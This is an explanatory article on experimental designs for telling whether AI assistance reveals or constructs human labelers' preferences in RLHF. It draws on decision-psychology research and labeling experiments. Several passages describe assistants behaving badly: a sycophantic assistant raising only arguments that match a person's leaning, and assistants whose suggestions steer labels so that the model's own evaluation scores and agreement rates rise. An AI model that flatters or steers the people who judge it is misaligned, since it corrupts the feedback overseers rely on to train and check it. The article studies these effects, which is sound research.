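# Experimental Designs for Detecting Preference Construction in Assisted Labeling

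## What does it mean for a label to reveal or construct a preference?

Preference labels are people's judgments of AI outputs, usually made by choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers of large language models use these labels to train the models toward responses that people favor, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers, the people who make these judgments, are also called annotators or raters. They increasingly have help from an AI assistant, which may point out a mistake in a response, look up a source or recommend an answer.

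When a label changes because the labeler can see an assistant's help, the help may have revealed a preference the labeler already held, or it may have constructed one. A preference is constructed if the help produced or reshaped it, and different help with the same information would have led to a different preference. To tell the two apart, researchers can vary which response the assistant favors, repeat the question after removing the assistant, compare the results with those from tasks that have known answers, or change the presentation while keeping the information constant. Much of the thinking behind these designs comes from an older dispute in psychology and economics about whether people have preferences before anyone asks for them.

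### How two replies become a reward

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about their job. They have been at the firm for six years, the pay is good, they dread every Monday, and they are thinking of resigning with nothing else lined up. The chatbot produces two replies, and a labeler has to pick one. The warm reply acknowledges how draining this must be, and asks what they would miss and what a good week at work would look like. The blunt reply tells them not to resign before they have an offer or six months of savings, warns that people who quit often cannot claim unemployment benefits, and lists three things to do this month. Both replies are competent, there is no reference answer, and sensible people will disagree about which is better.

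Labelers may be able to express more than a choice between two replies. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers who collect these ratings often still reduce them to a record of which reply won. That record is also purely relative, since a poor reply can win if the other is worse.

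A reward model then learns from many thousands of such choices. It takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a number, the reward, which developers use to train the chatbot. The usual bridge from choices to rewards is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so only the gap matters. Training adjusts the model to minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the recorded choices, which makes those choices more probable under the formula. A label to which the model gave a low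 probability moves the rewards more than one to which it gave a high probability. If 73 labelers in 100 pick the blunt reply, its reward ends up about 1 above the warm reply's.

The formula allows for noise, but it treats the rewards as quantities that existed before anyone asked the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the assumptions behind this: each person has a preference about the response, the task captures it, and combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They accept this as a fair approximation when labelers share an understanding of the criterion, have stable views, and use an interface that does not distort them. Much labeling meets these conditions, especially when one response is clearly better. The job replies are a harder case. Suppose labelers working alone split 50–50, but 73 in 100 choose the blunt reply after an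 assistant comments in its favor. A reward model fitted to the assisted labels would have a gap of 1 between the two replies, with no record of where it came from, while a model fitted to the unassisted labels would have no gap.

### What assistants add

The main forms of assistance differ in how much of the judgment they leave to the labeler. An assistant can supply evidence, such as a source or the result of running some code. It can write a critique that lists a response's faults. It can also recommend a label, with or without reasons. For the job replies, the evidence might be the official rule on unemployment benefits, the critique might be that the warm reply contains no plan, and the recommendation might be to label the blunt reply as better.

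Developers have practical reasons to assist labelers. A long program or a medical answer can contain an error that a labeler has no realistic chance of finding in the time available, and a label from someone who missed it trains the reward model on a mistaken judgment. Human labels are also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at about $500,000. Some teams replace labelers with an AI system altogether, while assistance keeps a person in the decision and saves some of their time. The case for assistance is strongest when there is something to find out, such as whether a program has an error. There is little to find out about the job replies, and a critique of them mostly draws attention to one consideration or another.

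### Are preferences there before the question?

The best-known evidence that people may construct preferences when asked for them comes from gambling experiments. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. A typical pair set a 99% chance of winning $4 (and a 1% chance of losing $1) against a 33% chance of winning $16 (and a 67% chance of losing $2). In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

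If people already have a preference before they are asked to choose between two bets and price them, they should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. In contrast, 144 students never chose the long shot and then priced the safer bet higher. Indifference does not explain these reversals, because students rated their preferences as equally strong whether they later reversed them or stayed consistent.

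Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether unreliability could explain the pattern. They assumed that each person has one true preference, which each task measures with its own error rate. If p is the probability of truly preferring the safer bet, then p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, but fitting the data from their three experiments required values of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. Even at p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) comes closest to those values, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. In the first experiment, they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the responses.

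The reversals persisted in a version with 14 students, careful instructions and real winnings. Afterwards the experimenter tried to talk 11 of the students out of their inconsistencies. Six agreed to change their answers fairly easily, and three more did so after learning how a trader could use the inconsistencies to take their points without playing a bet. Two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who price a bet start from the amount to win and adjust downward too little, whereas people who choose between two bets have no such starting point.

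In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded from this and two decades of further experiments that when choices are important, complex or unfamiliar, people construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". They do so partly from whatever the question makes easy to use. Slovic adopted the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson's idea of an "adaptive decision maker", who switches strategy with the task. This person may rely on the most prominent attribute, ignore what the options have in common, or bring in a new consideration that bolsters one side. An assistant's critique could encourage any of these strategies. For example, mentioning that the warm reply has no plan makes planning the prominent attribute.

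In one experiment that Slovic reviews, people chose between two highway safety programs, and 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programs equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have favored that program. Choosing between two options therefore favors the one that is better on whichever attribute seems most important. Pairwise labels are choices of this kind, so an unassisted label is a useful point of comparison but not a neutral record of what the labeler wants, and it may also be a construction.

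The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments in 1979 meant to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They controlled for thirteen possible flaws and still found preference reversals. Plott later responded with the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). The hypothesis is that people have coherent preferences, but their first decisions on an unfamiliar task express them badly. According to Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Plott called rationality a "process of discovery" in which incentives and experience lead people to considered choices that reflect stable underlying preferences.

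Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Slovic notes that two teams finally eliminated preference reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In the online experiment of *Preference discovery* (2025), participants had to learn by trial how much they valued a set of fictitious goods. They learned most of these values and reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. Because the experimenters had assigned the values in advance, the result shows that people can discover existing preferences, but not whether they have any about matters such as tone. But when Sugden and several colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis directly, they found that violations of the standard theory of rational choice often persisted through repeated, paid experience.

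Consistency that emerges under penalties is also ambiguous evidence, because penalties give people a reason to become consistent whether or not they had an underlying preference. Labelers face no such penalties. Someone who chooses between the job replies never learns whether the person resigned, or was glad of it. Even if Plott is entirely right about markets, most labeling lacks the conditions he relied on.

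In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), the marketing scholar Simonson defends pre-existing preferences without relying on markets. He grants that context and wording influence choices, but argues that much of the evidence for construction shows only that people find it hard to judge absolute values and tradeoffs, so they rely on whatever comparison is at hand. Someone may be unable to tell from a label whether a "medium" pillow will suit them and still sleep well or badly on it. A commentary, *The Synthesis of Preference*, reports the further charge that researchers had exaggerated construction by using methods chosen to bring it out. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply in defense of construction, argues that Simonson's notion of "inherent" preferences is unclear and that a constructed preference can be stable. If so, asking a labeler the same question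 again is not enough to detect construction. A labeler who gives the same answer next month may have had the preference all along, or may have built it today and kept it.

People may also have no preference at all. The political scientist Philip Converse studied surveys that put the same policy questions to the same Americans several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing. Answers from the first interview also predicted those in the third about as well as answers from the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second interview would have predicted the third better. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions and many of the rest answered more or less at random. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Researchers dispute how common they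 are. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* reexamined the same surveys and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of the public had true attitudes, arguing that a real attitude can allow some variation in responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues, who also measured inconsistency in two preference datasets, apply the idea to labeling. They separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences by the content being rated. A routine greeting gives a labeler nothing to have a preference about, but the labeler still has to rate it. The job replies involve several real considerations, and the labeler's answer can depend on which one comes to mind first.

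### Five explanations for a changed label

Suppose a labeler working alone would choose the warm reply, but chooses the blunt one when shown an assistant's comment. At least five things could explain the difference.

| Explanation | Meaning | In the job-advice example |
|---|---|---|
| Revelation | Assistance helps the labeler express a preference they already had | The labeler has always put practical advice first, but the kind tone hid the lack of any; the comment points it out |
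| Informed change | Assistance supplies a relevant fact, and the judgment follows from it | The labeler took the warning about unemployment benefits for scaremongering; the assistant shows the official rule |
| Construction | Assistance produces or reshapes the preference | The labeler had no settled view on comfort versus planning; the comment dwelt on planning, and one that dwelt on comfort would have kept them with the warm reply |
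| Compliance | The labeler records the assistant's answer without coming to prefer it | The labeler still likes the warm reply better, but assumes that the employer wants agreement |
| Random error | The label differs for reasons unrelated to the assistance | The labeler misclicked, or found the replies so close that either could have won |

A non-attitude is the state a labeler starts in, not a sixth explanation. A labeler who has no preference between the replies may go along with the comment, answer at random, or form a preference once the comment gives them a reason to.

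Developers usually hope for informed change, and it should not be counted as a distortion. But the line between informed change and construction is less clear than it looks in the table, because an assistant can make only true statements and still choose only those that favor the blunt reply. The test for construction is whether different assistance *with the same information* would have led to a different result, so an experimenter has to decide what counts as the same information before applying the test.

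The criterion can shift as well. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A comment that praises the blunt reply's three steps may change which of these senses the labeler applies without changing their tastes. If the instructions define "helpful" as actionable and the assistant quotes them, the labeler learns a fact about the task. If the instructions don't define it, the comment supplies the criterion, which is closer to construction.

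### When the difference matters

How much this distinction matters depends on what the labels are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that labelers can play and notes that developers seldom state which one they have in mind.

Under the extension model, labelers stand in for the designers and judge as the designers would. OpenAI's researchers described their InstructGPT project this way, saying they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened labelers partly for agreement with themselves. If a company wants its chatbot to be blunt about careers, an assistant that moves labelers toward the blunt reply serves much the same purpose as the written instructions. Under this model, it doesn't matter whether the labelers already held that preference, and the only danger is that the assistant might favor something the designers do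 not.

The evidence model treats labels as information about something beyond the designers' wishes, and Coyne divides it by what the labels are evidence of. If they are evidence of a fact, such as the rule on unemployment benefits, the goal is accuracy, and a label that changed for a good reason is a better label. Developers should still worry about construction and compliance in this case. Many labelers are more reliable than one because their mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes that come from a shared assistant do not cancel. If the labels are evidence of what a community prefers, construction does more basic damage because the assistant has altered the preferences the labels were supposed to measure, much as a leading question does in an opinion poll.

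On the authority model, labelers resemble a small legislature. Their judgments count because they are a representative sample of the public, not because they have found the right answer. Coyne argues that calibrating such labelers through worked examples, or overruling them when they deviate, undermines the independence on which their authority rests. A persuasive assistant can also undermine that independence, but less visibly. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which developers credit the public with decisions that they largely made themselves. Labels constructed by the developers' own assistant would fit that description well.

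Construction need not disqualify a label, even one that carries authority. Legislators and jurors often form their views during deliberation, and people don't think less of a verdict because the jurors arrived without one. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who held that physicians inevitably help construct their patients' preferences and should do so consciously while avoiding domination. The important questions for labels that carry authority are therefore who controlled the construction and whether the labelers could as easily have reached the opposite judgment.

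No single one of these models fully fits the two job replies. Coyne would leave tone mostly to the designers and factual questions to people with relevant knowledge, and recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. A single overall choice between the warm reply and the blunt one combines these qualities. If assistance shifts that choice, the shift could be harmless when the label is used to judge tone but a serious fault when it is used to measure what the public wants.

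## Why can an assisted label not settle the question by itself?

Suppose a dataset records that an assistant's comment favored the blunt reply and that the labeler then chose it. All five explanations fit this record: revelation, informed change, construction, compliance and random error. The record doesn't even show that anything changed, because the labeler might have chosen the blunt reply without the comment.

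Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If 7,000 of 10,000 labelers choose the blunt reply after such a comment, the 70% rate is precise, but it doesn't show how much each of these explanations contributes.

### Four labels for one labeler

Each explanation implies something about what the same labeler would have done in other circumstances. Statisticians use the term potential outcomes for the results that one person or thing would show under different treatments. As *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) sets out, the causal effect of a treatment is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it, and researchers only ever observe one of the two. For a labeler who compares the blunt reply (A) with the warm reply (B), four potential outcomes matter:

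- L₀, the label they give alone
- L_A, the label they give with an assistant that favors A
- L_B, the label they give with an assistant that favors B
- L_R, the label they give alone again later, after working with the assistant that favors A

A dataset of assisted labels might contain only L_A. Researchers can ask the same person to judge the pair twice, but the labeler may then remember the comment or their earlier answer. The simplest alternative is to randomly assign different labelers to the conditions and compare percentages. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them estimates the average effect of the assistance, but it doesn't identify whose labels the assistance changed.

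The table shows what each explanation predicts across many labelers if both assistants present the same facts and differ only in which reply they favor. Explanations with the same letter in a column predict the same result, so the comparison in that column can't tell them apart. The one cell without a letter contains a prediction that no other explanation makes.

| Explanation | Assistant favors A, compared with alone (L_A and L₀) | Assistant favors A, compared with assistant favors B (L_A and L_B) | Alone later, compared with alone at first (L_R and L₀) |
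|---|---|---|---|
| Revelation | More choose A (a) | No difference (a) | More choose A (a) |
| Informed change | More choose A (a) | No difference (a) | More choose A (a) |
| Construction | More choose A (a) | More choose A when the assistant favors it (b) | More choose A if the preference lasts (a); no difference if it fades (b) |
| Compliance | More choose A (a) | More choose A when the assistant favors it (b) | No difference (b) |
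| Random error | No difference | No difference (a) | No difference (b) |

No single test isolates preference construction. Comparing assisted with unassisted labels only rules out random error as the full explanation. Using assistants that favor opposite sides separates construction and compliance from the other explanations, and a retest can then separate compliance from a constructed preference that lasts. But a labeler who was sincerely persuaded by the assistant's comment for five minutes gives the same labels as one who went along with it without being persuaded.

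Revelation and informed change also have the same predictions in every column. To separate them, researchers would have to vary the facts, for example by showing some labelers only the official rule on benefits and others only a reminder to check for practical advice. The predictions are less clear-cut in practice, because labelers who complied may repeat their answer at the retest to look consistent, and labelers who learned a fact may forget it.

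### Who could the assistant have moved?

Suppose researchers randomly give half the labelers an assistant that favors A and the other half one that favors B. In the first group 70% choose A, and in the second 40% do. The steering effect is therefore 30 percentage points, but what these labelers prefer is less obvious.

The economists Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed a method for recovering preferences from choices that vary with a frame. In one of their examples, whether employees join a pension plan depends heavily on whether joining is the default. In assisted labeling, the frame is the side that the assistant favors.

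Goldin and Reck make four main assumptions. A person's preference does not depend on the frame (frame separability). The mix of people is the same under each frame (frame exogeneity), which random assignment guarantees. Anyone who would make the same choice under both frames prefers what they choose (the consistency principle). Finally, when a frame changes people's choices, it changes them all in the same direction (frame monotonicity). In assisted labeling, this means that no labeler would choose A when the assistant favors B and B when it favors A.

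Consider the 40% who choose A even though their assistant favors B. Under monotonicity, they would also have chosen A with the other assistant, so neither assistant moves them. By the same reasoning, the 30% who choose B when their assistant favors A would choose B either way. Because the two groups are alike on average, these percentages describe the same population. That leaves 30% who are movable and go wherever the assistant points. If Y_A and Y_B are the shares choosing A when the assistant favors A and B, then A's share among unmoved labelers is:

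Y_B / (Y_B + 1 − Y_A) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30) = 57%

The method needs only one label from each person, and it never identifies which individuals are movable.

Pooling labels from the two groups is simpler, but it doesn't reliably remove the assistant's influence. Goldin and Reck show that an even mixture of frames pulls the result toward 50%, because movable people split evenly. The effect is small in this example, where the pooled share choosing A is 55%, close to 57%. But if 8% of labelers always chose A, 2% always chose B and 90% were movable, the pooled share would be 53%, although 80% of the unmoved labelers chose A. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would treat the replies as nearly equal.

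An estimate based on unmoved labelers is less precise when there are few of them. With 200 labelers in each group, the formula in Goldin and Reck's online appendix (2018) gives the 57% a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 64%. If only 20% of labelers were unmoved, with the same split between A and B, the standard error would be 7.4 points.

### What do the movable labelers prefer?

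The data do not directly show what the movable 30% prefer. If they all prefer A, the population share is 70%, and if they all prefer B, it is 40%. If everyone has a preference, the true share must lie between these figures. If half of the movable labelers have none, between 40% and 55% of the population prefers A, and 15% prefers neither reply. Goldin and Reck assume that everybody has a strict preference, which is often reasonable for pensions but less so for two competent replies about resigning from a job. They also note that anyone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no preference worth counting can stop at the figure for unmoved people.

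The 57% can be applied to everyone if being movable is unrelated to which reply a person prefers. Goldin and Reck's pension data show how that condition can fail. Among new employees at a large American firm, 49% joined the plan when they had to sign up, and 86% did when the firm enrolled them automatically. By their method, the default left 63% unmoved, and 78% of those people preferred to join. But better-paid employees were less likely to be moved by the default and more likely to want the plan. Adjusting for pay, age, sex and race reduced the estimate for the movable employees to 71%. A different model, in which people stick with the default because the choice matters little to them, reduced it to 56%. The same choices therefore supported quite different conclusions about the employees the default had influenced. Labels would present the same difficulty if experienced labelers resist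 assistants more and also prefer blunter replies.

The unmoved group can also depend on which frames the researchers choose. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* reports a Dutch survey experiment on pension saving that tested two defaults, suspending contributions for three years and doubling them. Each default raised the share of people choosing that option by 22 percentage points. The suspension default had the most effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling default affected patient and especially impulsive people. Similarly, the labelers who resist a critique may not be the same ones who resist a recommended label.

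### Labelers who move against the assistant

Monotonicity is a demanding assumption for AI assistance. Someone who distrusts AI may treat its recommendation as a reason to choose the other reply. A weak argument for the blunt reply could also convince a labeler that no good argument for it exists. Goldin and Reck use the term frame-defiers for people who move against the frame. The two observed percentages are compatible with any share of defiers from 0 to 30%:

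| Defiers | Follow the assistant | Always choose A | Always choose B | A's share among the unmoved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 0% | 100% |

In every row, 70% of labels are A when the assistant favors A and 40% are A when it favors B. Without monotonicity, 57% is therefore only a minimum for A's share among labelers the assistant doesn't move. The possible range for A's share of the whole population widens from 40–70% to 10–100%, because in the last row only 10% of labelers have shown a preference by choosing consistently.

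Random answers have a similar effect. If 20% of labelers toss a coin, some will appear to defy the assistant by chance. Removing the coin-tossers from the example leaves 30% of all labelers who always choose A, 20% who always choose B and 30% who follow the assistant. A's share among those who always choose the same answer would then be 60%, which is higher than the formula's estimate.

Researchers can't confirm monotonicity from one label per person, but they can find evidence against it. If labelers who report distrusting AI choose A less often when the assistant favors A, the assumption is false. Goldin and Reck checked this by demographic group and found that automatic enrollment raised participation in every group. This doesn't rule out defiers, because participation also rises in a group that contains them if its followers outnumber them.

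### Movable labelers may be learning

Steering of 30 points does not show that 30% of labelers constructed their preferences, because some may be complying with the assistant and others may be learning from it. Suppose the assistant that favors the blunt reply shows the official rule on unemployment benefits, and the assistant that favors the warm reply leaves it out. A labeler who follows both assistants could be responding sensibly to different evidence.

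Giving both assistants the same facts only partly solves this, because a recommendation can itself be evidence. In *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, Caplin and Martin (2014) distinguish effects of layout, such as an option's place in a list, from effects of what the layout implies, such as how likely the first option is to be the best. Their experiments confirmed that the second kind exists. A labeler who knows that the assistant is usually right about employment law has reason to trust its verdict on the benefits warning, but less reason to follow its taste in tone.

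Goldin and Reck doubted that employees had read the default as advice from their employer. People following advice would have moved their contributions toward the default rate, but employees whom the firm had not enrolled automatically didn't. A comparable check for labeling would be to tell another group of labelers which reply the assistant recommended and that it chose at random. If the steering mostly disappeared, labelers had probably been treating the recommendation as evidence. If it persisted, that explanation would be less plausible.

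Some movable labelers may even be revealing a preference. In their online appendix, Goldin and Reck describe people who are unsure what they prefer and think carefully only when the likely benefit is worth the effort. Such a labeler might expect to prefer the warm reply but, on reflection, prefer the blunt one. When the assistant favors the blunt reply, they suspect a mistake, read both replies closely and discover that they do prefer the blunt one. When it favors the warm reply, they accept it without much thought. Both labels match the assistant, but the label for the blunt reply expresses a preference they already had.

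### Is the unassisted label any better?

So far, L₀ has served as the point of comparison, but there is a serious objection to giving it special status. A labeler working alone still reads instructions, sees the replies in some order and has limited time. These conditions can construct a preference too. If they do, comparing assisted with unassisted labels only compares one constructed preference with another.

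Some evidence from labeling supports this. Ghafouri and colleagues found an unassisted labeler who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Instructions and training also affect labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to judge behavior in a simple grid world by regret, roughly how far it fell short of the best available. A reward function learned from their labels produced near-optimal behavior more often than one learned from a control group's labels. Training people to judge by the reward collected along the way gave comparatively poor results.

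*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a standard for comparing options that doesn't assume any frame reveals a person's true preference. Someone unambiguously chooses one option over another if, roughly, they never choose the other when both are available. A labeler who picks the blunt reply when working alone and with either assistant meets this standard. If the labeler's choice depends on the assistant, the standard doesn't rank the replies, and it gives no special weight to the choice made alone.

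Bernheim and Rangel treat the facts available to a person as helping to define the options, and the way someone presents those facts as part of the frame. On this view, a labeler who chooses the warm reply before learning the rule on benefits and the blunt one afterward has not contradicted themselves. They may reasonably discount the earlier label, because they misunderstood what they were choosing between. Bernheim and Rangel would allow an analyst to discard that earlier, unassisted label given evidence of the misunderstanding, such as a test of what the labeler knew.

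Other ways of picking the right frame are less convincing. Researchers could ask labelers which of their two answers they endorse, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that this is another choice, made under its own conditions. Counting how many conditions favor each reply doesn't work either, because researchers could invent any number of variations of either assistant, and the condition in which labelers best understand the options might be rare.

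An experiment can still detect preference construction caused by the assistance, because comparing L_A with L_B doesn't require the unassisted label to be neutral. If 70% choose A with one assistant and 40% with the other, at least 30% of labelers would have given a different label with the other assistant, whatever they would have chosen alone. To attribute that difference to construction, researchers still have to rule out compliance, learning and the discovery of preferences labelers already had.

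Dividing the effect between the two assistants requires a baseline of unassisted labels. If 50% of people choose A when working alone, the assistant that favors A has added 20 points and the other has removed 10. If the instructions defined "helpful" as "actionable", perhaps 65% would choose A alone. The same assisted results would then mean that the first assistant had added only 5 points and the other had removed 25. Researchers therefore need to state the instructions, layout and time limit they used for unassisted labels, and describe any shift as relative to those conditions.

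According to this reply, an experiment can show that an assistant changed a preference without showing that the labeler's original preference was any less constructed. Revelation is also harder to establish than construction on this view, because it requires a preference that existed before the assistance. Finding no steering is not enough to establish that. If labelers had already learned from the instructions to equate helpfulness with practical advice, they might choose the blunt reply with either assistant, and a study that varied only the assistants would not detect the construction.

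## Does assistance pull labels toward the assistant's view?

The simplest test is to randomly assign labelers to judge the two job replies alone or with an assistant, then compare the labels. If 50% of the unassisted group and 70% of the assisted group choose the blunt reply, assistance raised that reply's share by about 20 percentage points.

But an assistant favors a side, supplies facts, and gives labelers more to read, which may make them spend longer on the task. Any of these could produce the 20 points. A stronger experiment gives everyone an assistant and randomizes the side it favors. If both versions present the same facts at about the same length, comparing them isolates the effect of favoring a side.

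### What each comparison measures

Let u be the share who choose reply A when working alone. Let c be the shift toward A that both assistants cause, whichever side they favor, and let s be the shift toward the favored side. If these effects simply add up, the shares choosing A with each assistant are:

Y_A = u + c + s (the assistant favors A)

Y_B = u + c − s (the assistant favors B)

The simple test compares Y_A with u, which measures c + s. The stronger test compares Y_A with Y_B, which measures 2s. In the earlier example, the share was 70% with assistant A, 40% with assistant B and 50% with no assistant, so s is 15 points and c is 5. Of the 20 points the simple test would measure, 15 come from the side the assistant favored and 5 from something both assistants did, such as getting people to read the blunt reply more carefully. This division assumes that the two assistants pull equally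 hard, but the 30-point steering figure does not depend on that assumption.

Randomizing which answer the assistant favors also takes fewer labelers than comparing assisted with unassisted labelers, provided the two assistants shift labels in opposite directions. Suppose 50% of labelers choose A without an assistant, 65% choose it with an assistant that favors A, and 35% choose it with one that favors B. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 167 labelers per group to compare 65% with 50%, but only about 40 to compare 65% with 35%.

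The simple test can also miss an influence entirely. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, participants first indicated which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary AI chat, or a chat with a model prompted to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. Suppose labelers start out evenly split between the job replies, and 20% on each side would change their minds if they thought it over alone. If a flattering assistant cuts that to 10% on each side, half of the labels favor each reply with or without the assistant, so the overall percentages show no effect even though the assistant kept one labeler in ten from changing sides. Choosing the assistant's side by coin toss makes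 its arguments independent of what labelers already think.

A null result from the simple test therefore doesn't rule out an effect of assistance. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to donate to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody, and neither kind of advice changed the average donation. This is evidence against a general pull toward generosity or selfishness, but the average could also stay the same if the conversations made some people more generous and others less. In addition, only the advised participants stated an initial preference before deciding, so the groups differed in more than the advice. To isolate the effect of assistance, an experimenter should ask everyone for a first answer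 or ask no one.

### Labelers who reviewed GPT-4's suggestions

The most informative application of the simple test to labeling is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 labelers and more than 7,000 annotations. Labelers tagged quotations by theme rather than choosing between two responses, but this task also had several defensible answers. The main material was 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about COVID-19, vaccines and community support. Labelers could apply any of 20 tags, such as "Family & Friends" for someone who mentioned relatives as a factor in a health decision.

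Each labeler worked in one condition and usually tagged 20 quotations, and five people tagged each quotation. The control group worked alone. A second group saw a list of tags from GPT-4, headed "Suggested tags". A third saw the same list under a heading that identified the tags as AI-generated. A fourth saw GPT-4's choices highlighted among the answer options. Labelers who saw GPT-4's tags could accept or ignore them.

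To measure the pull, Schroeder and colleagues combined the five people's answers into a crowd label, and calculated how many of GPT-4's tags the crowd had also applied:

overlap = (tags that both GPT-4 and the crowd applied) / (tags that GPT-4 applied)

They averaged this over the quotations and repeated it for stricter definitions of a crowd label.

| Labelers who must apply a tag for it to count | Overlap without assistance | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions (range across formats) |
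|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting produced the most unanimity, at 38%. Telling labelers that the tags came from AI had little effect. They rated the tags about as helpful as before, and the overlap stayed within the ranges in the table. The result also held beyond GPT-4. When the suggestions came from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the crowd applied 65% of them at the 3-of-5 threshold.

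These shifts could change what a researcher concludes about the people quoted. Unassisted crowds applied the tag "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotations, making it the rarest personal motivation for health decisions. Crowds who had seen GPT-4's list applied it to 19, which tied it for second most common.

Nothing suggests that the labelers stopped paying attention. They failed 11.6% of the comprehension checks, with no significant difference between conditions. Labelers with GPT-4's suggestions averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 for unassisted labelers, although some of that time went to an extra question about how good the suggestions were. Assisted labelers also reported more confidence in their answers.

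### How influenced labels flatter the model

Developers often use human labels to grade a model, and Schroeder and colleagues showed what happens when the model has influenced those labels. They used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's tags that are also in the human labels, and recall is the share of the human tags that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

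F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose GPT-4 applies a tag to 20 quotations, an unassisted crowd applies it to 10, and 8 quotations are in both sets. Precision is 8/20, recall is 8/10 and F1 is 0.53. Now suppose another crowd sees GPT-4's suggestions and tags the same 10 quotations plus 8 more that GPT-4 suggested. This crowd has tagged 18 quotations, 16 of them in common with GPT-4, so F1 rises to 0.84 even though GPT-4's output is the same.

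In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's F1 rose most on the tag for health education and support from community organizations, from 0.20 to 0.76. Its F1 on the tag for discussion of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81, which was already the highest unassisted score.

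Agreement among labelers rises for a similar reason. Researchers commonly treat agreement as a sign of quality because people who independently reach the same answer are probably responding to something real, but this inference fails if they have all seen the same suggestion. Suppose two labelers have no opinion, and each separately accepts an assistant's recommendation with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a coin. They both accept it 64% of the time and agree by chance in half of the remaining cases, so they agree 82% of the time overall. Reversing every recommendation would reverse most of their labels but leave the agreement rate unchanged.

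Recruiting more labelers doesn't help much. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that shared working conditions can correlate labelers' judgments and so reduce the effective sample size. If the errors of any two labelers have a correlation of ρ, then n labelers provide only as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five labelers are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 2.

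Written critiques may have the same effect as suggested tags. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small exercise in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique's long, balanced list of strengths and weaknesses may have drawn everyone toward the borderline. With four people and no random assignment, the exercise is only an illustration, but a team that judged its labels by agreement would have preferred the ratings made after reading the critique.

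Developers judge assisted preference labels by how well they agree with other labels. The reward-model paper *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people assisted by a language model matched a set of human-verified labels more often than unassisted people did, especially on objective tasks. This is a fair test if the verified labels are right for reasons that don't depend on the assistant. If the verifiers had used similar tools, some of the higher agreement would only show that the same tools lead people to the same answers.

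### Predicted ratings and matters of taste

For more than twenty years, experiments on recommender systems, which predict how much someone will like a film or product, have varied whether the influence pushes ratings up or down. They are useful here because a person's rating of how much they enjoyed a film can't be checked against a correct answer.

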